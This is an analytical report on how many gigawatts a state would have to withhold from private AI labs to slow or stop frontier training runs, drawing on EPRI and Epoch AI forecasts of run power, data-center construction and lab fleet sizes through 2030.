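# How much generating capacity a state would need to withhold to stall private frontier AI training

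## What would it mean to withhold power from private AI labs?

Private AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their most capable models in data centers that can draw as much electricity as a city. Withholding power means limiting how much of that electricity the labs can get, so that they train smaller models, finish later, or stop. A government might consider this if it backed its own AI project and did not want private rivals to succeed first. This report covers only how much electricity a government would have to withhold, not whether it has the legal power to do so.

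### Why a training run needs large and steady power

A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most compute-intensive AI models of its time. During the run, software feeds the model enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers to improve its predictions. The number of arithmetic operations this takes is called training compute and is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts recent frontier runs at around 10²⁶ FLOP.

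Every operation costs a little electricity. How little depends on hardware efficiency, the number of operations that chips perform per unit of electricity. Once a lab has settled on a model and bought its chips, the total energy for the run is more or less fixed, and the lab can only choose how fast to use it:

power = training compute ÷ (hardware efficiency × duration of the run)

Frontier training runs already last more than 100 days, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from EPRI, the US power industry's research institute. A lab could use a tenth of the power by training for ten times as long, but that would take about three years, and the model would be out of date by the time it was finished. To finish sooner, labs run huge numbers of chips at once. EPRI estimated that a frontier run in 2025 needed 100 to 150 megawatts (MW, thousandths of a gigawatt), compared with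 22 MW for OpenAI's GPT-4 in early 2023. The requirement has roughly doubled every year and could reach several gigawatts by 2030.

The supply also has to be steady. Chips in a training run constantly exchange results, so a problem in one part of a cluster holds up the rest. Energy is cheap compared with the hardware, as Ostrovsky points out, so leaving chips idle to save electricity costs more than it saves. An interruption need not ruin a run, because developers regularly save copies of the partly trained model, but each lost day delays the finish by about a day.

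A lab's largest training run uses only part of its electricity. Ostrovsky reports that AI companies use many times as much computing on experiments, dead ends and unreleased models as on final training runs. Labs also need power to answer users' requests, which is called inference. A lab's fleet power is all the power available for its AI computing. If a state takes a gigawatt from that fleet, the largest run may lose no power, because the lab can shut down other work instead.

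### Gigawatts, gigawatt-hours and what a grid can spare

A gigawatt (GW), one billion watts, is a rate of electricity use, and a gigawatt-hour is the amount used at that rate in an hour. A data center that draws 1 GW for 100 days uses 1 × 24 × 100 = 2,400 gigawatt-hours, or 2.4 terawatt-hours (TWh). Americans consumed about 4,200 TWh in 2025, so the data center would use a little under 0.06 percent of a year's consumption. US power plants generated more, 4,425 TWh, because some electricity never reaches a customer. EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), a forecast from the federal government's energy statisticians, gives the generation figure.

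For grid operators, the run is larger than that percentage suggests. Spread evenly over the year, 4,200 TWh is an average of about 480 GW, and a 1 GW run takes 0.2 percent of that for as long as it lasts. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate that all US data centers used 176 TWh in 2023, which is an average of 20 GW by the same conversion.

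Withholding power can lengthen a training run without changing the total energy it uses. A lab left with half a gigawatt could do the same 2.4 TWh of computing in 200 days, so any useful statement about withholding power must specify both a number of gigawatts and a length of time.

Published figures for data centers usually give IT power, which is the power the computing hardware needs. Facility power is what the whole site needs, including cooling. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts the largest site it tracks, the Anthropic–Amazon campus at New Carlisle, at about 1,037 MW of IT power in November 2026. Epoch AI estimates facility power by multiplying IT power by about 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for most others, so New Carlisle would need roughly 1.24 GW from its suppliers. Epoch AI reckons that about four in five of its IT power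 estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, a range of 740 to 1,450 MW for New Carlisle. These figures are also capacities. A site does not always draw its full capacity, and it may divide its chips among many jobs, so a training run at a 1 GW campus may use less than 1 GW.

Power plants have a similar pair of numbers. Nameplate capacity is a plant's maximum output, and peak-counted capacity is the part of it that planners count on during the highest demand they expect in a season. The gap is widest for wind and solar. North America added 30.5 GW of solar nameplate capacity in the year before summer 2026, but only 16.4 GW of that counts at the peak, according to the *2026 Summer Reliability Assessment* (2026) from NERC, which oversees the continent's grid reliability. Solar panels alone cannot supply even that 16.4 GW to data centers that run all night.

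The reserve margin is the capacity a grid expects to have above peak demand, as a percentage of that demand. NERC subtracts from peak demand the load that customers have agreed to cut when the grid operator asks. New England expected a peak of about 25 GW in summer 2026 and a margin of 14 percent, one percentage point above its planners' reference level. Adding a 1 GW data center without adding power plants would reduce the margin to roughly 10 percent.

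When a grid operator refuses to serve a data center or disconnects one, the grid's reserve margin goes up. A state can therefore deny power to private labs without any spare capacity, though it would need some to run a project of its own.

### Electricity as leverage

Labs already struggle to get power. Ostrovsky describes grid connections as a bottleneck that has pushed AI companies to generate electricity on their own sites. Anyone who can relieve that shortage has leverage, and some policy proposals would have governments offer such help as a reward. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, wants the federal government to help AI clusters of 5 GW and more with energy and permits if the companies meet strong security requirements. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing AI systems that companies use internally, lists secure energy and emergency power allocations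 among the incentives a government might offer companies that cooperate. If a lab cannot get enough power without this help, the government can also threaten to withhold it.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes a scenario closer to outright denial. If a government project monopolized the computing resources that frontier training requires, it could create a de facto ban on frontier runs elsewhere without anyone nationalizing a company. This argument applies only partly to electricity. Chips can't run without power, but a lab can buy gas turbines and generate its own electricity far more easily than it can manufacture its own advanced chips.

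The government's own project might resemble the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. A congressional advisory commission on China recommended in November 2024 that the United States fund an AI program on that model. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that such a project could have a single cluster drawing 7.4 GW by the end of 2027, about six times New Carlisle's present requirement, if spending reached the share of national income that the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program took at its height. The paper neither recommends nor predicts the project. Its scenario also pools private computing into the public effort, and the more complete the pooling, the fewer rivals there would be to hold back. Withholding power matters when the project and private labs exist side by side.

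A government could withhold capacity from private labs by using the electricity itself, without switching off any power plants. Berg and Ho would supply the public cluster's 7.4 GW from 8.8 GW of new gas-fired plants scheduled for 2027, much of it meant for data centers anyway, or by requisitioning output from existing plants nearby. Other data centers could not use that power, so the government could deny its rivals several gigawatts without announcing that it was doing so. If its own project needed less than it withheld, it could let the rest go to households and factories. The policy would therefore waste much less electricity than the phrase "withheld capacity" suggests, though the labs' chips would still sit idle.

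### Freezing power and cutting it

A government could impose a power freeze, under which labs keep the power they already use but get no more. Or it could impose a power cut, which takes away some or all of that power.

A freeze and a cut would affect the New Carlisle campus differently. Epoch AI expects the campus to grow from 1,037 MW of IT power to about 1,925 MW in 2028. A freeze in November 2026 would block the remaining 888 MW but would not affect chips already running. A cut would reduce the existing 1,037 MW, and the lab would have to decide that day which work to stop.

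Texas has already imposed something close to a freeze. On August 3, 2026, the governor ordered state regulators and ERCOT, which operates most of the state's grid, to audit every data center waiting for a connection and to let none proceed until the audit was complete. Requests to connect stood at more than 474 GW, over five times the grid's record peak demand, and about 90 percent came from data centers, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). The order covered data centers of all kinds, and its stated reasons were grid reliability and Texans' quality of life, not rivalry over AI. Later that month, Walton (2026) reported in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* that ERCOT hoped to finish by December. The order shows that a state can halt a very long queue at short notice, but it would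 be much harder to keep the queue halted for years against companies with hundreds of billions of dollars to spend.

Each project in the audit is also asked how much of its own electricity it will generate. The answers would matter even more if a government deliberately refused or removed labs' power, because the labs would immediately look for replacement supply, meaning power from other sources.

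Real examples of withholding power are milder. Texas Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, requires electricity users of 75 MW or more to draw less power when the grid is under strain, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. A lab can wait out a cut of a few hours, but a cut would have to last for weeks or months to set back a training run of 100 days or more by much.

### What counts as a stall

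People use "stalling" private AI training to mean slowing progress, keeping training runs from growing, or keeping capability from rising. These would require withholding very different amounts of power.

Labs can train more capable models without using more power, largely by improving algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a lab needs to reach a given level of capability. Effective compute, a rough stand-in for capability, is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. EPRI cites an estimate that over the past decade, better algorithms cut the compute needed to match earlier results by about two-thirds each year.

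In EPRI's worked example, each year training compute grows fourfold, hardware becomes 40 percent more efficient, and runs last 26 percent longer. If these trends continue, a lab whose largest run uses 1 GW will need 4 ÷ (1.4 × 1.26), or about 2.3, times as much power for next year's run, so any limit below 2.3 GW would slow it down. Including the threefold gain from algorithms gives the rest of the table.

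| Outcome | Power for the run a year later | Training compute | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No denial | about 2.3 GW | 4 times as much | 12 times as much |
| Run held at its present power | 1 GW | 1.8 times as much | 5.3 times as much |
| Training runs stop growing | about 570 MW | unchanged | 3 times as much |
| Capability stops rising | about 190 MW | one third as much | unchanged |

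The amount of power a state must withhold therefore depends on what it wants to stop. If it holds the run at its present power, progress slows a good deal, but the lab still trains a larger and considerably better model the next year. The state has to cut the run's power by 43 percent in the first year to stop training runs from growing, or by about 81 percent to stop capability from rising. It must then keep cutting because chips and algorithms keep improving. To keep capability from rising through a second year, it could leave the run only about 36 MW by the end of that year, not much more than GPT-4 used.

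The bottom row is the least certain. It assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same pace after the lab loses most of its power, but researchers find better algorithms partly through experiments that also need power. If the cut stopped those experiments, reducing the run itself by less than 81 percent might be enough to keep capability from rising. The threefold rate is also a past average, and faster improvement would require a deeper cut. Every figure in the table describes a single training run. The lab's fleet is larger than that, and unless the state limits the whole fleet, the lab can make up the run's losses by diverting capacity from other work.

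Whether a government needs to slow private labs or stop them depends on what it fears. If it only wants its own project to stay ahead, slowing its rivals may be enough, and it could do that by refusing new power connections without disconnecting anyone. If it wants to keep a particular capability out of private hands altogether, slowing the labs would only delay them, so the government would have to cut power they already use and keep cutting it every year.

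## How much power will the largest training runs need through 2030?

The most detailed public forecast is that the largest training runs will each need 1 to 2 GW in 2028 and 4 to 16 GW in 2030. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that collects data on AI computing, prepared it for EPRI's August 2025 white paper. The 2030 range is so wide that a state capping each run at 5 GW would not affect a 4 GW run but would cut the power for a 16 GW run by more than two-thirds.

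### How the forecast works

The formula for a run's power also works for growth rates:

power growth = training compute growth ÷ (run duration growth × hardware efficiency growth)

In EPRI's worked example, the compute used for training grows fourfold a year. If runs also get 26 percent longer each year, computing speed has to grow only 3.17 times a year. If chips become 40 percent more efficient each year, power grows 2.27 times a year. This is close to the actual growth in power for the leading models, which was about 2.2 times a year from 2018 to 2025.

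For the forecast itself, EPRI replaced the round numbers with ranges.

| Input | Past growth per year | Growth per year in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.2 times | 3.6 to 4.9 times |
| Hardware efficiency | 1.26 to 1.40 times | 1.33 to 1.52 times |
| Run duration | 1.26 to 1.5 times | 1.1 to 1.2 times |
| Resulting power | 2.2 times | 2.2 to 2.9 times |

The compute range comes from the growth rate since 2018 and its statistical uncertainty. EPRI expected that pace to hold in the near term because it had already continued through several changes in how labs build models, and because AI companies were spending enough to sustain it. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, could move some spending from training to inference, but they also need a good deal of training.

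The lower efficiency figure, 33 percent, is the average of two past rates, 26 and 40 percent. The upper figure adds a doubling, spread over five years, from training with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. Chips can in theory process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast, though labs may not get the full gain.

The forecast assumes that training runs will lengthen by 15 percent a year, more slowly than the historical 26 percent, so a 100-day run would become a 200-day run by 2030. EPRI cites a calculation that no run should last longer than 14 or 15 months, because a rival could start later with better chips and algorithms, finish on the same day, and have the better model. Competition probably keeps runs well short of that limit. If runs kept lengthening by 26 percent a year, with the other inputs at the middle of their ranges, power would grow by a factor of only about 2.3 a year.

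EPRI combined the three ranges by repeatedly drawing a random value from each and calculating the resulting power growth. The median was growth by a factor of 2.6 a year, and 80 percent of the results fell between 2.2 and 2.9.

### Which starting value gives 4 to 16 GW?

Small differences in the starting value matter because five years of growth multiplies them. The white paper's main text gives a baseline of around 100 MW in early 2025, but that doesn't reproduce the published range. Over five years, 100 MW grows to 5.2 GW if power increases 2.2-fold a year, and to 20.5 GW if it increases 2.9-fold.

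The starting value that reproduces EPRI's forecast is in Appendix C. EPRI fitted a trendline to the power used for models that ranked among the five largest by training compute when they appeared, then raised the line to roughly the 80th percentile to approximate the largest run at any time instead of a typical leader. The raised line reaches about 80 MW at the start of 2025. Three years of growth from there gives 0.85 to 1.95 GW, the forecast for 2028, and five years gives 4.1 to 16.4 GW, the forecast for 2030. The 2030 forecast is therefore for the start of that year. Growth at the same rates through the end of 2030 would give 9 to 48 GW.

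The largest training run documented by then was well above the line. xAI trained Grok 3 on at least 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at a Memphis site with a peak capacity of about 150 MW. Using that cluster as the starting point nearly doubles every result.

| Power at start of 2025 | Start of 2030, growing 2.2 times a year | 2.6 times a year | 2.9 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 MW (trendline) | 4.1 GW | 9.5 GW | 16.4 GW |
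| 100 MW (rounded baseline) | 5.2 GW | 11.9 GW | 20.5 GW |
| 150 MW (Grok 3 cluster) | 7.7 GW | 17.8 GW | 30.8 GW |

Either starting value is defensible. The trendline reaches 150 MW about ten months later, so xAI may have been early, and a single outlier is a poor base for extrapolation. But a government that wants to stop the largest run has to plan for the outlier. The bottom right figure, 31 GW, combines an unusually large start with unusually fast growth and is hard to believe. EPRI estimates that $371 billion buys about 10 GW of AI capacity, so a 31 GW cluster would cost more than $1.1 trillion.

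One weakness of the formula, which the white paper acknowledges, is that its inputs affect one another. If runs stop getting longer, labs might accept slower growth in compute, or they might build bigger clusters to keep compute growing fourfold. Only the bigger clusters would push power above its historical trend, and Epoch AI considers this the main reason growth could exceed the trend. The white paper therefore also shows the historical rate of 2.2 as a more conservative forecast.

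EPRI did not model in detail whether anyone could supply this much electricity, and it considered it unclear whether a 10 GW run would be feasible by 2030. It also expected fourfold compute growth to slow, "almost certainly by the 2030s," as the cost of a single cluster reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Its data also lag because they come from published models, whose training began at least several months before anyone outside the lab could estimate how much power it used.

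### What companies are building

A run can't draw 4 GW until the data centers for it are built, so the pace of construction is a way to check the forecast. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the record for IT power at a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. That is growth of 2.3 times a year, close to the historical growth in power per run.

| Date | Site with the record | IT power |
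|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 237 MW |
| February 2025 | xAI, Colossus 1 | 278 MW |
| June 2025 | Anthropic–Amazon, New Carlisle | 398 MW |
| December 2025 | Anthropic–Amazon, New Carlisle | 626 MW |
| March 2026 | Anthropic–Amazon, New Carlisle | 910 MW |
| June 2026 | xAI, Colossus 2 | 946 MW |
| October 2026 | Anthropic–Amazon, New Carlisle | 1,037 MW |
| February 2027 (planned) | xAI, Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW |
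| January 2028 (planned) | Meta, Hyperion | 1,676 MW |
| March 2028 (planned) | Anthropic–Amazon, New Carlisle | 1,925 MW |
| May 2028 (planned) | Microsoft, Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW |

The planned sites imply slower growth. The record rises by a factor of 2.2 in the just under 19 months from October 2026 to May 2028, doubling about every 17 months, or growing by a factor of 1.65 a year. If the ten-month doubling continued from October 2026, the record in May 2028 would be about 3.8 GW instead of 2.26 GW.

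Part of that slowdown may disappear, because Epoch AI includes a planned site only if construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion. According to Epoch AI's research page *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. A company could therefore break ground in early 2027 and open the largest site yet before the end of 2028. The database also covers only about 44 percent of the world's AI computing, across 86 sites, although the biggest campuses are the least likely to be missing.

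Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) forecasts that half of the proposed data centers above 100 MW will be built and half of those will reach their planned capacity, so only a quarter of the proposed power will end up in active use. This is a good reason to ignore most announcements of 5 or 10 GW campuses, but the same reduction would be too large for the sites in the table, which are already under construction.

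The plans that EPRI listed in August 2025 have held up fairly well. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had a target of 1.2 GW for 2026. By November 2026 it had about 824 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI, or roughly 1.0 to 1.15 GW with cooling. Meta planned 1.5 GW at Hyperion, in Louisiana, by the end of 2027, and the site is on course to have slightly more at the start of 2028. EPRI marked Microsoft's Wisconsin campus as possibly canceled or delayed. It is now about a year behind schedule and about 50% larger than planned, which makes it the biggest site on the list.

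Chip sales also point to slower growth in power demand after 2026. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the total computing capacity of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the largest run used a constant share of those chips, and the chips became 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, its power demand would grow by a factor of about 1.8 a year. In EPRI's forecast, the computing speed behind the largest run grows by a factor of about 3.7 a year, so the run's share of new chips would have to rise by almost half every year. One lab can do that for a time, but probably not for very long, because its competitors are trying to do the same.

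If growth in power slowed, computing could still grow faster than power, because each megawatt supports more computing every year. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Dividing that by the 2.3-fold growth in power gives an efficiency gain of about 43 percent a year, close to the 40 percent in EPRI's example. The planned Hyperion site should hold the equivalent of 3.7 million H100 chips in 2028 and provide about 2.9 times as much computing per megawatt as New Carlisle did in March 2026. Some of that difference comes from the two companies' choice of chips rather than progress over time.

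### Why a site's power is not a run's power

The forecast is for single training runs, while the construction data cover whole sites. In late 2024 the two had nearly the same power needs. Colossus 1 had about 139 MW of IT power that September, and training Grok 3 seems to have used most or all of it.

They have since diverged. Epoch AI lists Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users of Colossus 2, alongside its owner. Epoch AI also defines a site loosely, grouping buildings that have a common owner or operator and stand within roughly 10 km of each other, whether or not a network joins them. Amazon and Anthropic's campus will reportedly be able to support one massive training run, but EPRI notes that Amazon may use it for smaller models and inference if runs of that size prove unnecessary.

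A training run can also span more than one site. Google has trained Gemini models across data centers in several metropolitan areas, and it has reportedly linked clusters 15 to 50 miles apart. An October 2025 study by Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov, listed in Epoch AI's research collection *AI energy use*, describes how a developer could spread a 10 GW run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. They think developers will probably build multi-gigawatt sites first, since long distances slow the exchange of results and require a lot of new fiber-optic cable.

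EPRI's forecast includes cooling, so it should be compared with the power of whole facilities. Using Epoch AI's multiplier of 1.2, that is about 1.24 GW for New Carlisle now, 2.0 GW for Hyperion and 2.7 GW for Fairwater Wisconsin. Under EPRI's forecast, a run would need 0.39 to 0.67 GW at the start of 2027, or about a third to just over half of New Carlisle's power. A year later it would need 0.85 to 1.95 GW, and the upper figure is nearly all of Hyperion's power.

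The buildings for EPRI's 2028 forecast already exist or are under construction. Its 2030 forecast for a single run ranges from 4.1 GW, which would need one and a half campuses the size of Fairwater Wisconsin, to 16.4 GW, which would need six. If the power of the largest single site keeps growing, even at the slower rate of the planned sites, it would reach about 6 GW of facility power by the start of 2030. A run in the lower half of EPRI's range could then fit at one site, or nearly so, while a run in the upper half would require networked sites or a return to much faster construction.

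### What models released in 2026 used

Labs have sites that could support training runs of several hundred megawatts, but there is little evidence that they have been using them for runs that large. In July 2026, Ostrovsky put recent frontier training at around 10²⁶ operations, which is less than the roughly 4 × 10²⁶ that EPRI gives for Grok 3, released in February 2025.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, relays a similar statement from Anthropic. Its frontier models for the most part took no more than 10²⁶ operations, and many took considerably less. The figure includes post-training, the further training that follows the main run. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic was talking about most of the Claude models it released in 2026, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

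Grok 3's training run drew about 150 MW for roughly 120 days. A run of 10²⁶ operations on the same hardware would use a quarter of the energy, or about 45 MW for 100 days, and newer chips would need less. A lab with a 1 GW site could finish the smaller run in four or five days.

If compute kept to the trend of growing 4.2 times a year from Grok 3's level, the largest run would reach about 7 × 10²⁷ operations by early 2027, seventy times Anthropic's figure. Either the biggest runs of 2026 have not been described publicly, or growth in the largest run has slowed while labs put their new capacity into experiments, inference and many medium-sized models, or both. Labs rarely publish enough to settle this, and Anthropic's statement is about only one company.

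If the slower reading is right, a government would find it harder to stall frontier training by limiting electricity. Suppose it capped each private lab at 500 MW, expecting to block the runs that EPRI's forecast implies for 2027. A lab could still train a model with 10²⁶ operations using less than a tenth of that power. If such a model is enough to advance frontier capabilities, the state would have to set a far lower cap than any forecast of the largest run suggests.

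### Other projections for 2030

Other projections fall near the middle of EPRI's range. Ostrovsky writes that frontier training could require 10 GW by the end of the decade. An Epoch AI summary, reposted by the website Human Progress, gives 9 GW for the leading AI supercomputer in 2030 if power keeps doubling each year, though a single training run might not use the whole machine. Five doublings reach 9 GW from about 280 MW, roughly the power Colossus 1 had in early 2025, after xAI had doubled the cluster that trained Grok 3.

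EPRI's Appendix D uses the same research to estimate that the power of leading supercomputers grew by a factor of 1.88 to 1.95 a year, a little slower than the power used to train the leading models. Starting from the trendline value of 80 MW, those rates give only about 2 GW at the start of 2030. The difference between 2 and 9 GW comes almost entirely from the starting value.

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU), says a single training run could need up to 1 GW at one location by 2028 and up to 8 GW by 2030. An earlier analysis that Epoch AI cites found that training compute could keep growing fourfold a year through 2030, with the largest run needing over 5 GW.

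Agreement among these figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI produced most of them from overlapping data and nearly all of them extend the same trend. None is a forecast from the companies that would pay for the runs.

In March 2025 Anthropic made a much higher prediction, that frontier runs would need networked clusters drawing 5 GW by 2027. EPRI described this as much faster than the historical trend. The largest site due to operate by the end of 2027 has less than a third of that in IT power, so a 5 GW run in 2027 would have to link several of the world's biggest campuses. With a year to go and most of Anthropic's own models trained with 10²⁶ operations or fewer, the prediction looks too high.

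### Low, middle and high values for 2026 to 2030

The estimates below give the facility power of one of the largest runs at the start of each year. The three estimates differ only in growth rate. All start from the Grok 3 cluster's 150 MW at the start of 2025, because Grok 3 was a real run and a state would have to plan for the largest one. The last column gives the facility power of the largest single site, operating or under construction, calculated with the multiplier of 1.2.

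| Start of year | Low (1.65 times a year) | Middle (2.2 times a year) | High (2.6 times a year) | Largest single site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.25 GW | 0.33 GW | 0.39 GW | 0.75 GW |
| 2027 | 0.41 GW | 0.73 GW | 1.0 GW | 1.2 GW |
| 2028 | 0.67 GW | 1.6 GW | 2.6 GW | 2.0 GW |
| 2029 | 1.1 GW | 3.5 GW | 6.9 GW | 2.7 GW |
| 2030 | 1.8 GW | 7.7 GW | 18 GW | no larger site under construction yet |

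The low rate is the growth rate of the planned record sites from late 2026 to 2028. It nearly matches EPRI's estimate that the power needs of all installed AI chips were growing by a factor of 1.64 a year, so at this rate the largest run's share of the industry's electricity would stop rising. The middle rate is the historical growth in power per run since 2018. It gives a 2030 figure near the middle of EPRI's range and a little below the projections of 8 to 10 GW.

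The high rate is the median of EPRI's simulation. Applied to this larger starting point, it gives a result slightly above the published maximum. An 18 GW run would need twice the power that OpenAI's entire Stargate program is due to reach by 2029, which Epoch AI puts at about 9 GW. At EPRI's prices, the cluster would cost about $660 billion. The 18 GW figure is a reasonable upper limit for planning rather than a forecast.

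Through the start of 2028, sites that companies have built or are building can supply the power in the middle column. After that, reaching the middle column would require campuses that nobody has started building or linking several campuses together. Evidence from chip sales and from the models of 2026 suggests the true figure is more likely to be below the middle column than above it. It could even be below the low column if other labs' largest runs resemble the ones Anthropic has described.

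The high value is two and a half times the low one at the start of 2027 and ten times the low one at the start of 2030. A government could therefore set a limit for next year with some confidence, but it would have to keep revising any limit it set for the end of the decade.

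## How much power would a lab have to lose before its largest run stopped?

A lab can keep its largest run going by taking power from its other work. If a state withheld 1 GW to stop a 1 GW run, a lab that had 2 GW or more would give up 1 GW of other work and finish the run on time.

### Fleet power minus what the run needs

Suppose a lab has fleet power F, its largest run needs N, and the state takes away L. The lab has F − L left, and the run can continue at full speed as long as that is at least N. The state therefore slows or stops the run only if

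L > F − N

A hypothetical lab with a 10 GW fleet and a 2 GW run would have to lose more than 8 GW before the run slowed down. If the state withheld 2 GW, the lab would still have four times the power the run needs.

This makes a larger run easier to stop. If the same lab's run used 4 GW, the lab would have to lose only a little over 6 GW before the run stopped. A lab can divert power from users and experiments to the run, so a lab with a popular product is harder to stall than one that does little except train.

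If five labs each have 10 GW and use 4 GW for training, each must lose more than 6 GW before its training run stops. Together they must lose more than 30 GW of their 50 GW, assuming the state spreads the loss evenly. If it took all 30 GW from three of the labs, the other two would continue training.

It also assumes that the labs don't rent computing to one another. If they do, one run can continue until the five labs together have less than 4 GW, a loss of more than 46 GW. Rivals already make such deals. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, which owns the competing lab SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), $1.25 billion a month for all of the Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2.

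### How much power the labs have

OpenAI is the only leading lab that has published its power capacity over time. It had 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. These figures most likely refer to IT power, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which estimates the computing available to five labs.

The figure for Anthropic, 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. OpenAI had an interest in making its rival look small, and Epoch AI allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. Anthropic's reported spending on cloud computing in 2025 was only 42 percent of OpenAI's, which might suggest a smaller fleet, but Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips.

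For the other three labs, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives computing capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing speed. Recent fleets get roughly 1,000 H100 equivalents from each megawatt of IT power, so dividing by 1,000 gives a lab's approximate IT power in megawatts. The last column below assumes a run that needs 0.3 GW of IT power, about the middle estimate for one of the largest runs at the start of 2026.

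| Lab, end of 2025 | H100 equivalents | IT power | Loss that would slow a 0.3 GW run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.9 GW | more than 1.6 GW |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.6 GW | more than 1.3 GW |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 1.4 GW | more than 1.1 GW |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 1.0 GW | more than 0.7 GW |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.6 GW | more than 0.3 GW |
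| All five | 6.13 million | 6.5 GW | more than 5.0 GW |

The Google and Meta figures are rough, because neither company says how it divides its chips between its AI lab and products such as advertising. DeepMind could have had from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100 equivalents. Both companies could also move chips from those products to their labs, which would raise the power loss needed to stop a lab's largest run.

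Fleets have grown quickly since then. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. OpenAI's own estimate for Anthropic was lower, at 3 to 4 GW by that date and 7 to 8 GW by the end of 2027, according to Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*.

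The middle estimate for a run at the start of 2027 is about 0.6 GW of IT power. If OpenAI has 5.5 GW by then, it would have to lose more than 4.9 GW, or 89 percent of its capacity, before such a run slowed. If Anthropic has 3.5 GW, it would have to lose 83 percent. Anthropic says it trained most of its models with at most 10²⁶ operations each. A run of that size needs so little power that the state would have to withhold nearly all of a lab's capacity to slow it.

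OpenAI expects its capacity to reach the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027 and plans to have 30 GW by 2030. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) reports that by April 2026 it had signed contracts for 10 GW, a goal originally set for 2029. Some of this contracted capacity may come online late. If OpenAI had 30 GW of facility power at the start of 2030, it could lose about 22 GW before a 7.7 GW run, the middle estimate for that date, slowed down. An 18 GW run, the high estimate, would not slow down until the lab had lost 12 GW.

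### Power for the whole AI industry

The world's AI chips would have needed up to about 30 GW at the end of 2025 if all of them had been running. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of around 20 million H100s by then. At 1,000 H100s per megawatt, those chips would need 20 GW of IT power, or 24 to 28 GW with cooling. Older chips would raise the total because they use more power for the same work. But many of the chips were still in storage or awaiting installation. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of 12 to 16 million H100s were operating, which implies about 14 to 22 GW.

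By late 2026, Epoch AI counted 20.4 GW of facility power at the 99 AI sites it tracks. If those sites hold about half of the world's AI computing, the worldwide total is now around 40 GW.

EPRI projected more than 50 GW for the United States in 2030, with individual methods ranging from 30 to 70 GW. Ostrovsky projects 100 GW if present trends continue. The higher figure now looks more plausible. EPRI started from 10 GW worldwide in early 2025, and at its growth rate of 64 percent a year, the total would have reached only 27 GW by the end of 2026.

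The five leading labs probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and other workloads. If a state limited only the five labs' own chips, the labs could try to rent others that were still running.

### What share goes to the largest run?

Accounts of how labs divide their computing usually distinguish training, experiments and inference. In 2024 OpenAI reportedly spent $3 billion on training, about $2 billion on inference and $1 billion on research computing. The main runs took less than half of this total, because "training" in these accounts covers much more than the runs that produced released models. The research figure is too low for a single year, because OpenAI spread the cost over several years.

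*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Around $500 million of that, or 9.6 percent, paid for final training runs. The rest went to running experiments at various scales, generating synthetic training data, and training models that OpenAI never released.

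The pattern was similar at two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs took 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. Three companies are a small sample, and the estimates have wide error bars, but final runs came to less than a quarter in each case.

The split between research and inference varies by company and year. Epoch AI found that OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between the two in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, about 60 percent of its reported cloud bill of $6.8 billion. According to older figures in EPRI's white paper, Google used 60 percent of its machine-learning energy for inference, while Facebook gave 70 percent of its AI power capacity to inference, 20 percent to training and 10 percent to experiments.

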